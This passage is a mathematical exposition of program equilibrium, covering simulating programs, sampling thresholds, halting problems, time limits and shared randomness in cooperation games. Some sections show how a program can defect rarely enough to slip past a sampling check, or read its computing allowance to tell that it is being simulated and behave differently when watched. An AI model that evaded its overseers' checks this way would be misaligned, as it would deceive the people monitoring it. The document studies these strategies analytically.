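Bob can read Ann's cutoff in her code and choose a program that defects just rarely enough to get away with it. Suppose that his program could cooperate every time, but Ann tolerates some defections in case it has faults. If it defects with probability δ, Bob keeps an extra δ on average but loses 3 whenever Ann's program punishes him. Compared with full cooperation, he gains

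δ − 3 × (chance of punishment).

A rule that cooperates if at least nine of ten runs cooperate punishes Bob only if two or more runs defect. There are 45 pairs of runs, so for small δ the chance of this is about 45δ², and Bob's gain is about δ − 135δ². The gain is largest at δ = 1/270, or about 0.4%, where it is roughly 0.002. If he defected 5% of the time, he would face an 8.6% chance of punishment and lose about 0.21 overall.

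The table below illustrates the same calculation for other cutoffs, without the approximation. In each row, Bob chooses the defection rate that maximizes his payoff.

| Ann cooperates if at least | Bob's defection rate | Bob's gain | Ann's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 runs cooperate | 5.9% | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| 9 of 10 runs cooperate | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 950 of 1,000 runs cooperate | 3.1% | 0.030 | 0.09 |
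| 9,500 of 10,000 runs cooperate | 4.3% | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| 990 of 1,000 runs cooperate | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Bob gains about fifteen times as much against the 950 of 1,000 rule as against the 9 of 10 rule, even though the first has a smaller margin and gives Ann a far better estimate. With ten runs, the observed frequency is so unreliable that even if Bob defects only occasionally, he risks defecting in two of them, one more than the rule allows. With 1,000 runs, the frequency is usually close to the true rate, so Bob can defect almost as often as the cutoff allows with little risk. With a margin of 5 points, his gain rises towards 0.05 as the number of runs grows.

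Even with 10,000 runs, Bob earns only about 1.4% more than he would by always cooperating. Each time he defects, Ann loses three times what he gains, so her total loss is at least three times his total gain. Against any rule in the table, Bob can do slightly better than by always cooperating, so none of these rules quite supports full cooperation as a program equilibrium.

### Shrinking the margin

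If Ann makes more runs, she should reduce the margin. She can keep the false-alarm rate at 1% by making the margin proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of runs. With a required rate of 95%, the margin is about 5 percentage points for 100 runs, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000.

Suppose Bob's program defects 5% of the time by accident, exactly as Ann's standard allows, and he considers adding deliberate defections. If Ann makes 1,000 runs with a margin of 5 points, his best total defection rate is about 7.3%, which earns him an extra 0.02. If she reduces the margin to 1.6 points, each percentage point he adds initially raises his chance of punishment by about 4 points. That gains him 0.01 and loses him about 0.13, so he has no reason to add any.

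Ann can also make false alarms rarer while she shrinks the margin, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√k. If she sets it to √(ln k/(2k)), for example, Hoeffding's inequality limits the false-alarm rate to 1/k. With 100 runs the margin is about 15 points and the limit is 1%. With 10,000 runs the margin is 2.1 points and the limit is 0.01%.

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, found a similar rule for repeated offences. In his model a person can commit an offence deliberately, but even someone who tries to obey the law commits it by accident with a known probability a. Society sees the offence but not the intention. In the policy he proposes, society punishes an offence only if the person's past offence rate exceeds a plus a margin, and after t periods the margin is

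√(2c × a(1 − a) × ln(ln t) / t), with c greater than 1.

With a = 5% and c close to 1, the margin falls from about 3.8 percentage points after 100 periods to 1.4 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 10,000. Rasmusen (2001) explains in his notes on the paper that after 1,000 repetitions, even a slightly high average is good evidence of deliberate offending.

Rubinstein proves that under this policy an innocent person is punished only a finite number of times, and that nobody can raise their long-run average payoff by offending on purpose. If the margin were constant and above zero, a person could add deliberate offences at a rate of half the margin and, after some early bad luck, never be punished again. Society would keep punishing innocent people forever if the margin were zero.

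His margin shrinks a little more slowly than 1/√t because society checks the record after every period. Each check can raise a false alarm, and the factor ln(ln t) is just enough to keep the total number of false alarms finite. Ann's program checks Bob's only once per game, so she doesn't need this factor if she accepts a constant false-alarm rate.

### Weighing the two errors

The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on how much harm each does. Wald lets the investigator decide which risks are acceptable, and Rubinstein writes that for one-off offences the law has to consider whether a possible injustice or weaker deterrence is worse.

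If deterrence is all that matters, the two errors count equally. Let α be the false-alarm rate when Bob complies with Ann's standard, and β the missed-detection rate if he commits some breach. The breach raises his chance of punishment from α to 1 − β. If it saves him d, it doesn't pay as long as

3 × (1 − α − β) ≥ d.

An extra percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the same result in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

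This condition is often easy to meet. Suppose Ann makes ten runs and punishes if fewer than eight cooperate. She then punishes a program that cooperates 95% of the time in 1.2% of games, and one that cooperates 90% of the time in 7.0% of games. This test is very poor at telling the two programs apart, since it misses the less cooperative one 93% of the time. But if Bob switches from the first program to the second, the extra 5.9 percentage points of punishment lower his payoff by about 0.18, while the additional defections raise it by only 0.05. Ten runs are therefore enough to deter him, although reliably identifying his program would take several hundred.

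Ann can use this slack to reduce false alarms. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, argue that the cost of punishment explains why criminal courts demand such strong evidence. Each false alarm in Ann's game likewise lowers the two players' combined payoff by 2. If her rule deters breaches, most opponents will comply, so nearly all her mistakes will be false alarms. She then has good reason to choose the most lenient rule that still deters.

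Ann's rule can't deter programs whose authors never considered it, so against these she has to compare how much she loses directly from each error. In the trust game, she loses 1 if she wrongly refuses a program that is always fair, but 3 if she wrongly trusts one that is always greedy. When both kinds are equally common, she should accept up to three more percentage points of false alarms to avoid one point of missed detections.

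## Why two simulating programs cannot simply run each other many times

In the examples so far, Ann could run Bob's program 59 or 922 times because Bob's program never ran hers. Now suppose both players submit the same kind of program, which cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program k times before deciding. Each of Ann's k runs of Bob's program may then start k runs of her own program, each of those may start k more, and nothing guarantees that the process ends.

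### Runs that multiply

Each execution of such a program starts k runs with probability 1 − ε, or k(1 − ε) runs on average. The next level down contains [k(1 − ε)]² runs on average, the one below that [k(1 − ε)]³, and so on. With k = 1 the levels shrink, but with k = 2 and ε = 0.1 each level is on average 1.8 times as large as the last, and the tenth contains about 357 runs.

Cooper and colleagues work out how often a process like this comes to an end. They have in mind a three-player game in which each program runs both of its opponents once, but the arithmetic is the same for two players whose programs each take two runs. Let f(t) be the chance that the nesting below one execution goes at most t levels deep. A program that cooperates at once starts no runs, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, the program either cooperates at once, with probability ε, or starts two runs that must both finish within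 t − 1 levels. The two runs use separate random numbers, so

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) × f(t − 1)².

With ε = 0.1, the first four values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110. They creep up towards 1/9 and never pass it. To see why, suppose that f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 in this case. Then

f(t) ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε/(1 − ε).

The first value, ε, is below this limit, so no later value exceeds the limit. Ann's program therefore reaches an action in only about 11% of games and waits forever in the rest. Bob's program, which draws its own random numbers, also acts in only about 11% of games, so both programs act in only about 1.2%.

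For k runs, the square in the equation becomes a k-th power. The right-hand side, plotted against f(t − 1), equals 1 when f(t − 1) = 1. Its slope at that point is k(1 − ε), the average number of runs that one execution starts. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before that point and must cross it at a lower value. The values of f climb from ε towards this crossing but never pass it. With ε = 0.1, the crossing is at 11.1% for two runs, 10.1% for three and barely above 10% for ten. A program that takes ten runs almost never halts unless its first random draw makes it cooperate without running anyone.

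Simulation can be impractical even when it is certain to halt. With k = 2 and ε = 0.5, the process ends with probability 1, but each level contains one run on average, so the expected total number of runs is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Raising ε to 0.6 lowers the expected total to five runs, including the one in the real game.

Stopping at the first defection saved Ann many runs before, but it doesn't help here because two cooperative programs never defect against each other.

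With more than two players, a program can pick one opponent at random and run only that one. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including herself, and each defector keeps 2. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), partly because they also copy each other. The first player gains q from defecting but loses q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from each of the other two, so she doesn't benefit as long as ε is at most 1/3. The method relies on a punishment that harms everyone, since a program that runs one random opponent can't determine who defected first.

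### How much punishment is left

A larger ε makes the runs eventually end. But Filan remarks in the AXRP interview that a program with ε above a half is hardly simulating any more. The effect on deterrence is easy to calculate when both players submit the same program.

The program is certain to halt only if k(1 − ε) is at most 1, so it can simulate in at most 1/k of games. In the rest it cooperates without simulating, so even an opponent that always defects goes unpunished at least 1 − 1/k of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player either gives the other 3 or keeps 1, a constant defector earns 1 + 3ε against Ann's program, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. The table shows what the defector earns when ε is at its minimum, 1 − 1/k.

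| Runs (k) | Largest chance of simulating | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 100% | just over 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.70 |

Two runs can deter Bob. Three leave him indifferent, and from four upwards he does better by always defecting. In general, let g be what a player gains by defecting and h the harm from being punished, and suppose that the two simply add up, as they do here. Deterrence requires (1 − ε)h ≥ g, and certain halting requires 1 − ε ≤ 1/k. Both can hold only if

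k ≤ h/g.

Since three runs also take infinitely long on average, two is the largest practical number in this game.

Extra runs don't make occasional defections easier to catch either. Suppose Bob's program never runs Ann's and defects with a small probability δ. Ann's runs of it then produce k(1 − ε)δ defections on average. Two copies of her program halt when they play each other only if k(1 − ε) ≤ 1, so this average is at most δ. The probability of catching at least one defection can't exceed the average, and a one-run copier with a tiny ε already catches one with probability close to δ. Making k runs at a time gives Ann no more runs on average and bunches them into fewer games. A detection probability of at most δ is too low for the trust game, where Ann has to refuse about twice as often as Bob is greedy.

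### Opponents that seldom or never run back

The limit is looser if the two programs differ. One execution of Ann's program must lead, through Bob's, to no more than one further run of hers on average. Suppose that Ann's program runs Bob's five times with probability 0.4 and otherwise cooperates, while Bob's runs hers once with probability 0.4 and otherwise cooperates. Ann's program starts two runs on average and Bob's starts 0.4, so each execution of Ann's leads to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 further runs of hers, and both programs halt. Ann's needs fifteen executions on average to reach an action, counting runs of both programs, and Bob's needs seven. Each program punishes a constant defector 40% of the time, so the defector gains 1 but loses 1.2 on average, and both sides still have a reason to cooperate.

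Ann gets five runs this way only because Bob uses just one. Each program must simulate at least a third of the time to deter the other player, so the product of the two run counts can be at most nine in this game, or (h/g)² in general.

At the extreme, Bob's program never runs Ann's, and the limit disappears. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which only one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, and suggests that this could make trust and cooperation easier. One-sided simulation suits the trust game, where Ann gains nothing by letting down a fair partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it leaves Bob's program unable to punish Ann for defecting. If his program always cooperates, Ann can replace her sampling program with one that always defects and earn 4.

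Ann would also have to know in advance that Bob's program won't run hers. *The Darwin Game*, an account of a programming tournament by one of its entrants, describes a crude test for this. The entrant wanted to run dozens of simulations per turn and worried, among other things, about slow opponents, so his program simulated only those with at most two opening parentheses in their code. Defining the two required functions uses both, leaving none for function calls. He suspected that someone could get a trap past this test, but thought it safe enough because he hadn't told anyone about it. The test also excluded opponents that call a random number generator, for which a second or third run would have been most informative.

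### Fixing the depth first

Cooper and colleagues' main programs determine how deeply simulations will nest before running any. Each program searches its list of random numbers for the first one below ε. That number's position in the list is the program's time step, which corresponds to the round number in a repeated game. At time step 1, the program acts without running any programs. At later steps, it runs the players' programs, including its own, on the list with its beginning removed, so each run is at an earlier time step.

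Ann's draws in the earlier example were 0.62, 0.35 and 0.07, with ε = 0.1. The third number is the first below 0.1, so her program is at time step 3. It runs both programs on the list that starts with 0.35, where they are at step 2, and on the list that starts with 0.07, where they are at step 1. Each of the two runs at step 2 also runs both programs at step 1, which makes eight runs in all. No branch continues past step 1. The nesting always ends, provided the other program uses its random numbers in a similar way.

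The number of runs still grows quickly. With two players, a program at time step s causes 3^(s−1) − 1 runs, or 19,682 at step 10, the average step when ε = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, although the programs halt with probability 1.

Most of these runs are duplicates, however. In the example with eight runs, six are at step 1, three of Ann's program and three of Bob's. Within each group of three, the code and random numbers are identical. If the programs store each result the first time and look it up afterwards, a technique called memoization, step 3 needs only four different runs and step 10 only eighteen. The expected running time is then finite. It grows like a power of 1/ε, as long as the rule that turns the observed actions into a choice is reasonably quick.

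Storing results saves so much work because all the runs draw on one list of random numbers, but sharing the list also makes the results a poor substitute for an independent sample. Looking up the same run a hundred times gives only one observation. Runs at different time steps use overlapping parts of the list, so one unlucky number can affect many of them.

### Independent samples at earlier steps

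In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that combines a fixed depth with repeated sampling. It first draws its own time step, from a distribution that can differ between players. Then, for each earlier step, it does the following:

1. It deals its remaining random numbers into k separate lists, as if dealing cards into k hands.
2. It changes the first number of each list so that a program that reads the list finds itself at the chosen step.
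3. It runs the opponent's program once on each list and averages the actions.

The program runs an opponent's code k times for each step before some cutoff and once for each step after that. It also checks whether a defection it observed was a response to another player's defection. Every run is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the nesting ends however large k is.

Two simulating programs can take a very long time to run each other many times. When Ann required perfect cooperation, k = 59 runs caught a 5% defector with 95% reliability. With the same k and no cutoff, and counting only runs of the other player's program, a program at time step 2 makes 59 runs. The total is 3,599 at step 3 and 215,999 at step 4, and each further step multiplies it by about 60.

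Storing results hardly reduces these totals. Of the 215,999 runs at step 4, 205,379 are three levels deep, and each of those has its own random numbers. Ann could save some runs by making one batch of 59 at step 1 and reusing it everywhere, but every run at step 2 would then react to the same batch. If that batch happened to contain too many defections, all 59 runs at step 2 might punish, and Ann's 59 observations would agree because they all depended on the same unlucky batch.

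The running time also limits which distributions of time steps are practical. If each step is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before, that fraction must be below 1/60 to keep the average number of runs finite. The program would then be at step 1 more than 98% of the time and cooperate without running anyone, which brings back the problem of weak deterrence. With the cutoff, the number of runs only doubles with each step beyond it, but Ann then has only one run of Bob's program at each of those steps.

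Alternatively, the programs could agree on a highest time step. Cooper and colleagues point out the danger of this when they discuss random lists of limited length. A program at the highest step knows that it can't be in a simulation, so it can defect unobserved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program at the step before then has no reason to cooperate either, because only programs at the highest step could react to its defection, and they defect anyway. Cooper and colleagues hope that the gain from exploiting this shrinks to nothing as the highest step grows, but a high limit would require too many runs if a program takes 59 at each earlier step.

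Nobody has shown how much cooperation the sampling program can sustain. An unproved conjecture concerns a simpler game in which each player directly receives k independent samples of the others' behaviour at the early time steps and fewer at the later ones. The printed statement supposes that certain payoffs are stable in that game, but it omits the conclusion. The natural conclusion would be that programs of the sketched kind can sustain the same payoffs, but even that would not show how close they come to the most that simulation can achieve.

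### Running out of time

Real computers also impose time limits, which can cause retaliation even without a misleading sample. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which runs its opponent once and copies the action, but defects if the run takes longer than one second. It can therefore defect against a slow program that would have cooperated with it.

This can happen against the ε-grounded FairBot, because the two programs run each other in turn until the FairBot draws a number below ε. Suppose one second is enough for twenty of these draws. With ε = 0.1, the chance that all twenty fail is

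0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

BudgetBot then defects in about 12% of games. The FairBot defects in about 11%, because the BudgetBot it runs can also time out. With ε = 0.01, BudgetBot defects in about 82% of games.

A higher limit solves the problem for programs that run their opponent once. Allowing 44 draws keeps BudgetBot's timeouts below 1% when ε = 0.1, and allowing 459 does the same when ε = 0.01. A high enough limit also works for programs that look for proofs about each other. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes a 2019 result by Andrew Critch on programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

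When two programs each simulate the other twice with ε = 0.1, 89% of their simulations would never end, so no time limit is long enough for them. If the programs defect when time runs out, each cooperates in at most one game in nine. Each player then earns at most about 1.22, even though both programs would have cooperated if their simulations had finished.

A reader's comment under the forum post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, called gas, which it can divide among the programs it runs. This guarantees that the simulations end, but running many of them uses up the gas after a few levels of nesting. If every call starts two more, 1,000 calls cover about nine levels, and if every call starts ten more, they cover fewer than three. A program that runs out still has to choose an action. If it defects, it may punish a cooperative opponent, and if it cooperates,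 an opponent can make it cooperate by wasting its gas. The allowance could also reveal to a program that it is being simulated. Bob's program has less gas when Ann's program runs it than in the real game, so if it can read its own allowance, it can cooperate when the allowance is small and defect when it is full.

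## Opponents that randomise on purpose

Suppose that Bob's program cooperates with Ann's 90% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gives 3 or keeps 1. So far we have treated its defections as either accidents or attempts to cheat, but Bob could have other reasons for writing such a program.

- Ann and Bob may have agreed on it. In the outcome they chose, Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates 90% of the time, which earns her 2.7 and him 3.1.
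- The defections may be a threat that Bob's program carries out only with some probability. For example, it might punish half the defections it observes, and observe one in a fifth of its games.
- Bob may have promised to cooperate every time, in the hope that Ann would take an occasional defection for bad luck.

In all of these cases, a run of Bob's program returns Defect with probability 10%. A defection is equally likely whatever the reason for it, so seeing one gives Ann no evidence about which reason applies. More runs would only give her a more precise estimate of the rate. To learn why Bob's program defects, she would have to know what the players had agreed, or how the program treats other opponents.

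Ann's response rules can't tell the reasons apart either.

| Ann's rule | Ann defects | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0% | 3.10 |
| Copy one run, or match an estimate | 10% | 2.80 |
| Punish unless 9 of 10 runs cooperate | 26.4% | 2.31 |
| Punish unless 59 of 59 runs cooperate | 99.8% | 0.11 |

If the players agreed on the mixture, Bob should get 3.1, and every rule except the first punishes him for keeping the agreement. Even the mildest gives him a reason to abandon the mixture, because against a copier he earns 3 by always cooperating and only 2.8 by mixing as agreed. If he promised to cooperate every time, the first rule rewards him for breaking that promise, while the others rightly deter him. If his program's defections were punishments, Ann's response gives it more defections to punish.

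### An even mix of charity and greed

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player ought to mix about evenly. It is a milder version of the earlier trust game, in which Ann can keep $3 or send it to Bob. Bob now returns $4 if he is charitable and $2 if he is greedy. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are:

| | Bob is charitable | Bob is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
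| **Ann sends** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |

If Ann always sends and Bob is greedy half the time, each gets $3 on average. Ann could also get $3 by keeping her money, so Bob has to be charitable slightly more than half the time for sending to earn her more. But if Ann always sends, Bob does best by always being greedy. Her program therefore has to tolerate some greed but punish Bob if he is greedy more often than that.

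The program from Oesterheld's 2018 paper can't do this. In its general form, it runs the opponent once and applies a rule to the one action it sees. Bob's program returns a greedy action about half the time even when it keeps to the agreement, so a rule that lets Ann always send must also send after a greedy action. Bob could then be greedy every time, and Ann would still send.

Ann could try a compromise. Suppose her program always sends after a charitable run and sends with probability 1/2 after a greedy one. If Bob's program is greedy with probability x, hers sends with probability 1 − x/2. Leaving aside the small chance that it acts without running anyone, Bob's expected payoff is

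(1 − x/2) × (2 + 2x) = 2 + x − x².

This is highest at x = 1/2, so Bob does mix evenly. But Ann then keeps her money in a quarter of all games, even though Bob's program behaves just as she wanted. Bob earns 2.25 instead of 3, and Ann gains nothing from refusing him.

### A schedule in place of chance

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by replacing Bob's coin flip with a fixed sequence. Their programs can run an opponent at any time step earlier than their own. Bob's program is charitable at odd steps and greedy at even ones. Ann's program checks how Bob's program acted one step earlier. It keeps the money if that step was odd and Bob's program was greedy, and otherwise sends the money.

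Bob's action is still unpredictable in the real game, because his time step depends on his own random numbers. With ε = 0.1, he is at an odd step with probability

1/(2 − ε) = 1/1.9 ≈ 52.6%.

Ann therefore earns about 3.05 and Bob about 2.95. But the schedule fixes the action for each step, so when Ann's program runs Bob's at a particular step, it can compare the result with the required action. One greedy action at an odd step proves that Bob has departed from the schedule, and a program that follows the schedule never triggers a false alarm.

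Suppose Bob adds greedy actions at odd steps, so that his overall rate of greed rises by y. Ann's program observes such an action with probability 0.9y, since it must be one step further on than the action it checks. Bob's payoff becomes

(1 − 0.9y) × (2.947 + 2y).

He earns 2.91 at y = 5%, slightly less than before, and 2.11 if he is always greedy. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε shows that the schedule deters extra greed as long as ε is below about 0.29.

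Other mixtures work the same way. To cooperate 60% of the time, a program could repeat a pattern of five actions, three of them cooperative. The order matters unless ε is very small, because earlier steps are more likely. With ε = 0.1, the pattern C, D, C, D, C gives a cooperation rate of 60.2%, while C, C, C, D, D gives 66.2%.

However, the players must agree on the schedule itself as well as the rate of greed. If Bob has never heard of the schedule and submits a program that flips a fair coin at every step, Ann's program refuses him in about 24% of games. If he uses the same schedule shifted by one step, so that he is greedy at odd steps, she refuses him in about 47%, though his rate of greed is only five percentage points higher than agreed. The schedule therefore brings back some of the fragility of programs that compare source code.

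### Defections tied to a shared number

A schedule exposes departures only if the simulated copies of Bob's program reveal them. Cooper and colleagues show how a program can limit what its copies reveal. Recall the list of random numbers that put Ann's program at time step 3:

0.62, 0.35, 0.07, …

Ann's program runs Bob's on shorter versions of this list, one starting at 0.35 and one at 0.07. Suppose the number after 0.07 is 0.41. Bob writes a program that finds the first number below 0.1 and defects if the number after it is below 0.05. Both shorter lists contain 0.07 followed by 0.41, so every copy of Bob's program reads 0.41 and cooperates. If 0.07 had been followed by 0.03 instead, every copy would have defected.

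Ann's record therefore shows either only cooperation or, with 5% probability, only defection. In the real game, Bob's program reads its own list and defects 5% of the time, regardless of Ann's record. In general, if Bob defects with probability q, Ann detects his defection with probability at most q, however many runs she makes. With 59 independent runs, she would detect a 5% defector 95% of the time, but here she detects him only 5% of the time.

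Tolerance also stops working when all the runs agree. Suppose Ann accepts a defection rate of 5%. With independent runs and a margin, she would almost always cooperate with a program that defects at that rate. But if the runs all agree, she observes a rate of either 0% or 100%, and no reasonable margin covers 100%. The one-run copier, the estimate matcher and the threshold punisher then all behave identically again.

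In the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player either gives the other 3 or keeps 1, catching a defection of probability q with probability close to q is enough to deter it, because a player loses three times as much from the punishment as it gains from the defection. Cooper and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their programs. If each player's choice adds a separate amount to everyone's payoffs, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to.

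Their counterexample is a game between three pirates, numbered 1 to 3, who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Pirates who defect try to run off with more than their share. The first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

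Suppose pirate 1 ties her defection to a shared number and defects with probability 3/4. The other two each catch her with probability at most 3/4, independently of one another and of what she does in the real game. They have two ways of punishing her:

- If they hire lawyers, both must do so at once, which happens in 9/16 of games. She then gets 9. In the other 7/16 she gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, or 13 on average. Her overall payoff is 10.75.
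- If they defect, she still gets 14 whenever she defects herself, because she comes first in numerical order. When she cooperates, she gets 10 only if neither of the others defects. Her overall payoff is about 10.66.

Both are better than the 10 she would get by cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two punishments does better against her. By the same formulas, defecting 3/4 of the time is a good choice because lawyers deter her only if she defects more than about 88% of the time, and defection deters her only if she defects less than about 69% of the time. The others see only that she defected, so they can't adjust the punishment to a rate in between.

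Independent samples would defeat this trick. The sampling program from the previous section splits its random numbers into separate lists, so Bob's copies would no longer share one number. But a program can also make its defection depend on its own time step, and Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates can't sustain full cooperation even if they see the exact probabilities of the others' actions at every earlier step.

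To see why, take the latest step that pirate 1 reaches or passes with a probability of at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from that step on. Defecting in return can't deter her, since she gets 14 at least three quarters of the time, which is already 10.5 on average. The others must hire lawyers. Let d be the probability that she defects and e the probability that pirate 2 is far enough along to notice. Even if pirate 3 always notices, she gains 4 with probability d(1 − e) and loses 1 with probability e, so deterrence requires

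e ≥ 4d/(4d + 1),

which is at least 3/4 when d is at least 3/4. Pirate 2 must therefore reach the next step with a probability of at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could defect from that step on, and by the same argument pirate 1 must then reach the step after it with a probability of at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of her step as the latest one.

### Punishing private randomness

The pirates can cooperate if their programs all receive the same list of random numbers. In this setting, Cooper and colleagues give each program a private list as well. The shared list determines the time step, so all the programs are at the same one and see the same record. If the record shows a defection, both of the other pirates notice it and hire lawyers together. A pirate who defects gains at most 4 if the defection comes at the present step, when nobody can see it yet, and loses at least 1 if it lies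 at an earlier one. For any step that the programs reach, these cases have probabilities of ε and 1 − ε. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as

4ε ≤ 1 − ε,

or ε ≤ 1/5.

The private lists could bring back the old ambiguity, since one run of a program that used its private list would again show only what it might do. To prevent this, the programs run each other in a way that returns a flag instead of an action if the simulated program reads its private list. The flag shows only that the program read the list, not whether the numbers affected its action.

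The equilibrium programs follow an agreed sequence of actions and punish the first player to depart from it. A flag counts as a departure. This separates the reasons for randomizing that a single action left mixed up:

- Players who have agreed on a mixture can use a fixed schedule or, with a small extension, the shared numbers. If Bob is to be greedy whenever a shared number is below 0.5, Ann's program can read the same number and check.
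- Punishers may need to be unpredictable, since the harshest punishment in some games is itself a mixture. They can read their private lists. Their runs return flags, but only after someone else has departed from the sequence, so nobody punishes them for it.
- A player who wants to hide an occasional defection has nowhere to hide it. A private number raises a flag, and a shared number gives the same result in the record as in the game.

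The rule also penalizes harmless randomizers. Suppose Bob's program always cooperates but reads one private number to choose between two equally good ways of searching through data. Every run of it returns a flag. With ε = 0.1, Ann's program cooperates in the 10% of games in which it has no record and defects in the rest. Bob earns 0.3 instead of 3, while Ann earns 3.9. The result would be the same if his program read the number and then ignored it.

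Cooper and colleagues mention a gentler version that punishes a player only until the player no longer gains by deviating, assuming the worst about what the flag conceals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob gains at most 1 from a concealed defection and loses 3 from a punishment, so brief punishments would be enough, though they would still fall on programs that did nothing wrong.

The players also need a way to generate the shared list. Each player could include a random number in their program, and the programs could add these numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If everyone else draws their number uniformly between 0 and 1, no player can bias the result by choosing their own. However, a list generated from such numbers has limited length, which reintroduces the problem of a highest time step that nobody observes.

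### Learning the probabilities but not the action

Some players have a good reason to keep their random numbers private. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Bob must put the profits from a joint venture into a password-protected account. If Ann could predict everything his program does, she could predict the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, a random password protects him and they can cooperate, but a rule against private randomness would forbid that password.

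In their model, only Ann can simulate, and she pays a fixed cost to do so. Simulation reveals either the action Bob's program will take or only the probability of each action. Ann then chooses whatever is best for herself. Their main example is another trust game, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. If Ann lends Bob money and he cooperates, each earns 20. If he defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. If she doesn't lend, both get nothing.

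Suppose simulating Bob's program lowers Ann's payoff by 2. If the simulation reveals the action his program will take, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits a defecting program 2% of the time. Ann simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts him without checking. She earns 17.6 on average and he earns 20, so both are much better off than if she walked away.

If simulation reveals only the probabilities, this cooperation breaks down. Ann would lend even if Bob's program cooperated only 99% of the time, since she would still expect a profit. At 85%, her expected profit is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2, which just covers the cost of simulation. Bob can go lower still, because Ann has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to lend. She will lend as long as his program cooperates at least 100/120 ≈ 83.3% of the time. At that rate she expects no profit from lending, so she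 has no reason to pay for the simulation, and without it she won't lend.

This example has no false alarms because Ann knows the exact probabilities. But she can't hold Bob to a stricter standard, because she decides after seeing his program, when refusing one that cooperates 99% of the time would only hurt her. In a program game, she could submit a program that refuses any opponent that cooperates less than 100% of the time, and Bob would have to meet that standard or be refused.

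Cooperation survives if Ann can also choose partial trust, which Bob's program can't distinguish from full trust. In this option, each earns 10 if Bob cooperates, while Ann loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if he defects. Ann prefers full trust as long as

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p),

or p ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88%. Bob does not want to go below this, because Ann would switch to partial trust and he would lose more than he gained. At 88% Ann makes a profit, so simulation can be worth its cost.

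Kovařík and colleagues prove that the game then has an equilibrium in which Bob usually submits the 88% program but sometimes submits one that always defects, while Ann either simulates or gives partial trust without simulating. If simulating reduces Ann's payoff by 2, this works out to Bob submitting the defecting program 8% of the time and Ann simulating 31% of the time. Ann earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

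They also prove that learning the probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players if Bob can observe Ann's choice before he acts. Bob could then treat partial trust as harshly as he liked, so it would no longer protect Ann. They leave simulation through repeated random samples to future work.

### Mixing for an observer with few samples

A player with a good reason to randomize must still expect others to judge its mixture from a limited number of observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies how such a player should adjust. A leader commits to a mixture, and a follower observes N independent actions from it, treats the observed frequencies as the true ones, and chooses the best response to them. The model fits security patrols, for example, where an attacker watches some patrols before choosing a target.

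In one of their examples, the leader chooses an action with probability p. The leader earns p if the follower believes that p is at most 1/2, and loses p otherwise. If the follower knew p, the leader would choose exactly 1/2 and earn 0.5. But if the follower estimates p from an odd number of observations, the observed frequency is above 1/2 half the time, so the same choice earns the leader 0 on average. More observations don't help, because the estimate gets closer to 1/2 but is still equally likely to fall on either side.

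The leader can avoid this by moving away from the boundary. The table below shows the best p in this example for different numbers of observations.

| Observations | Best p | Leader's payoff | Payoff at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 31% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 101 | about 40% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1,001 | about 46% | 0.45 | 0 |

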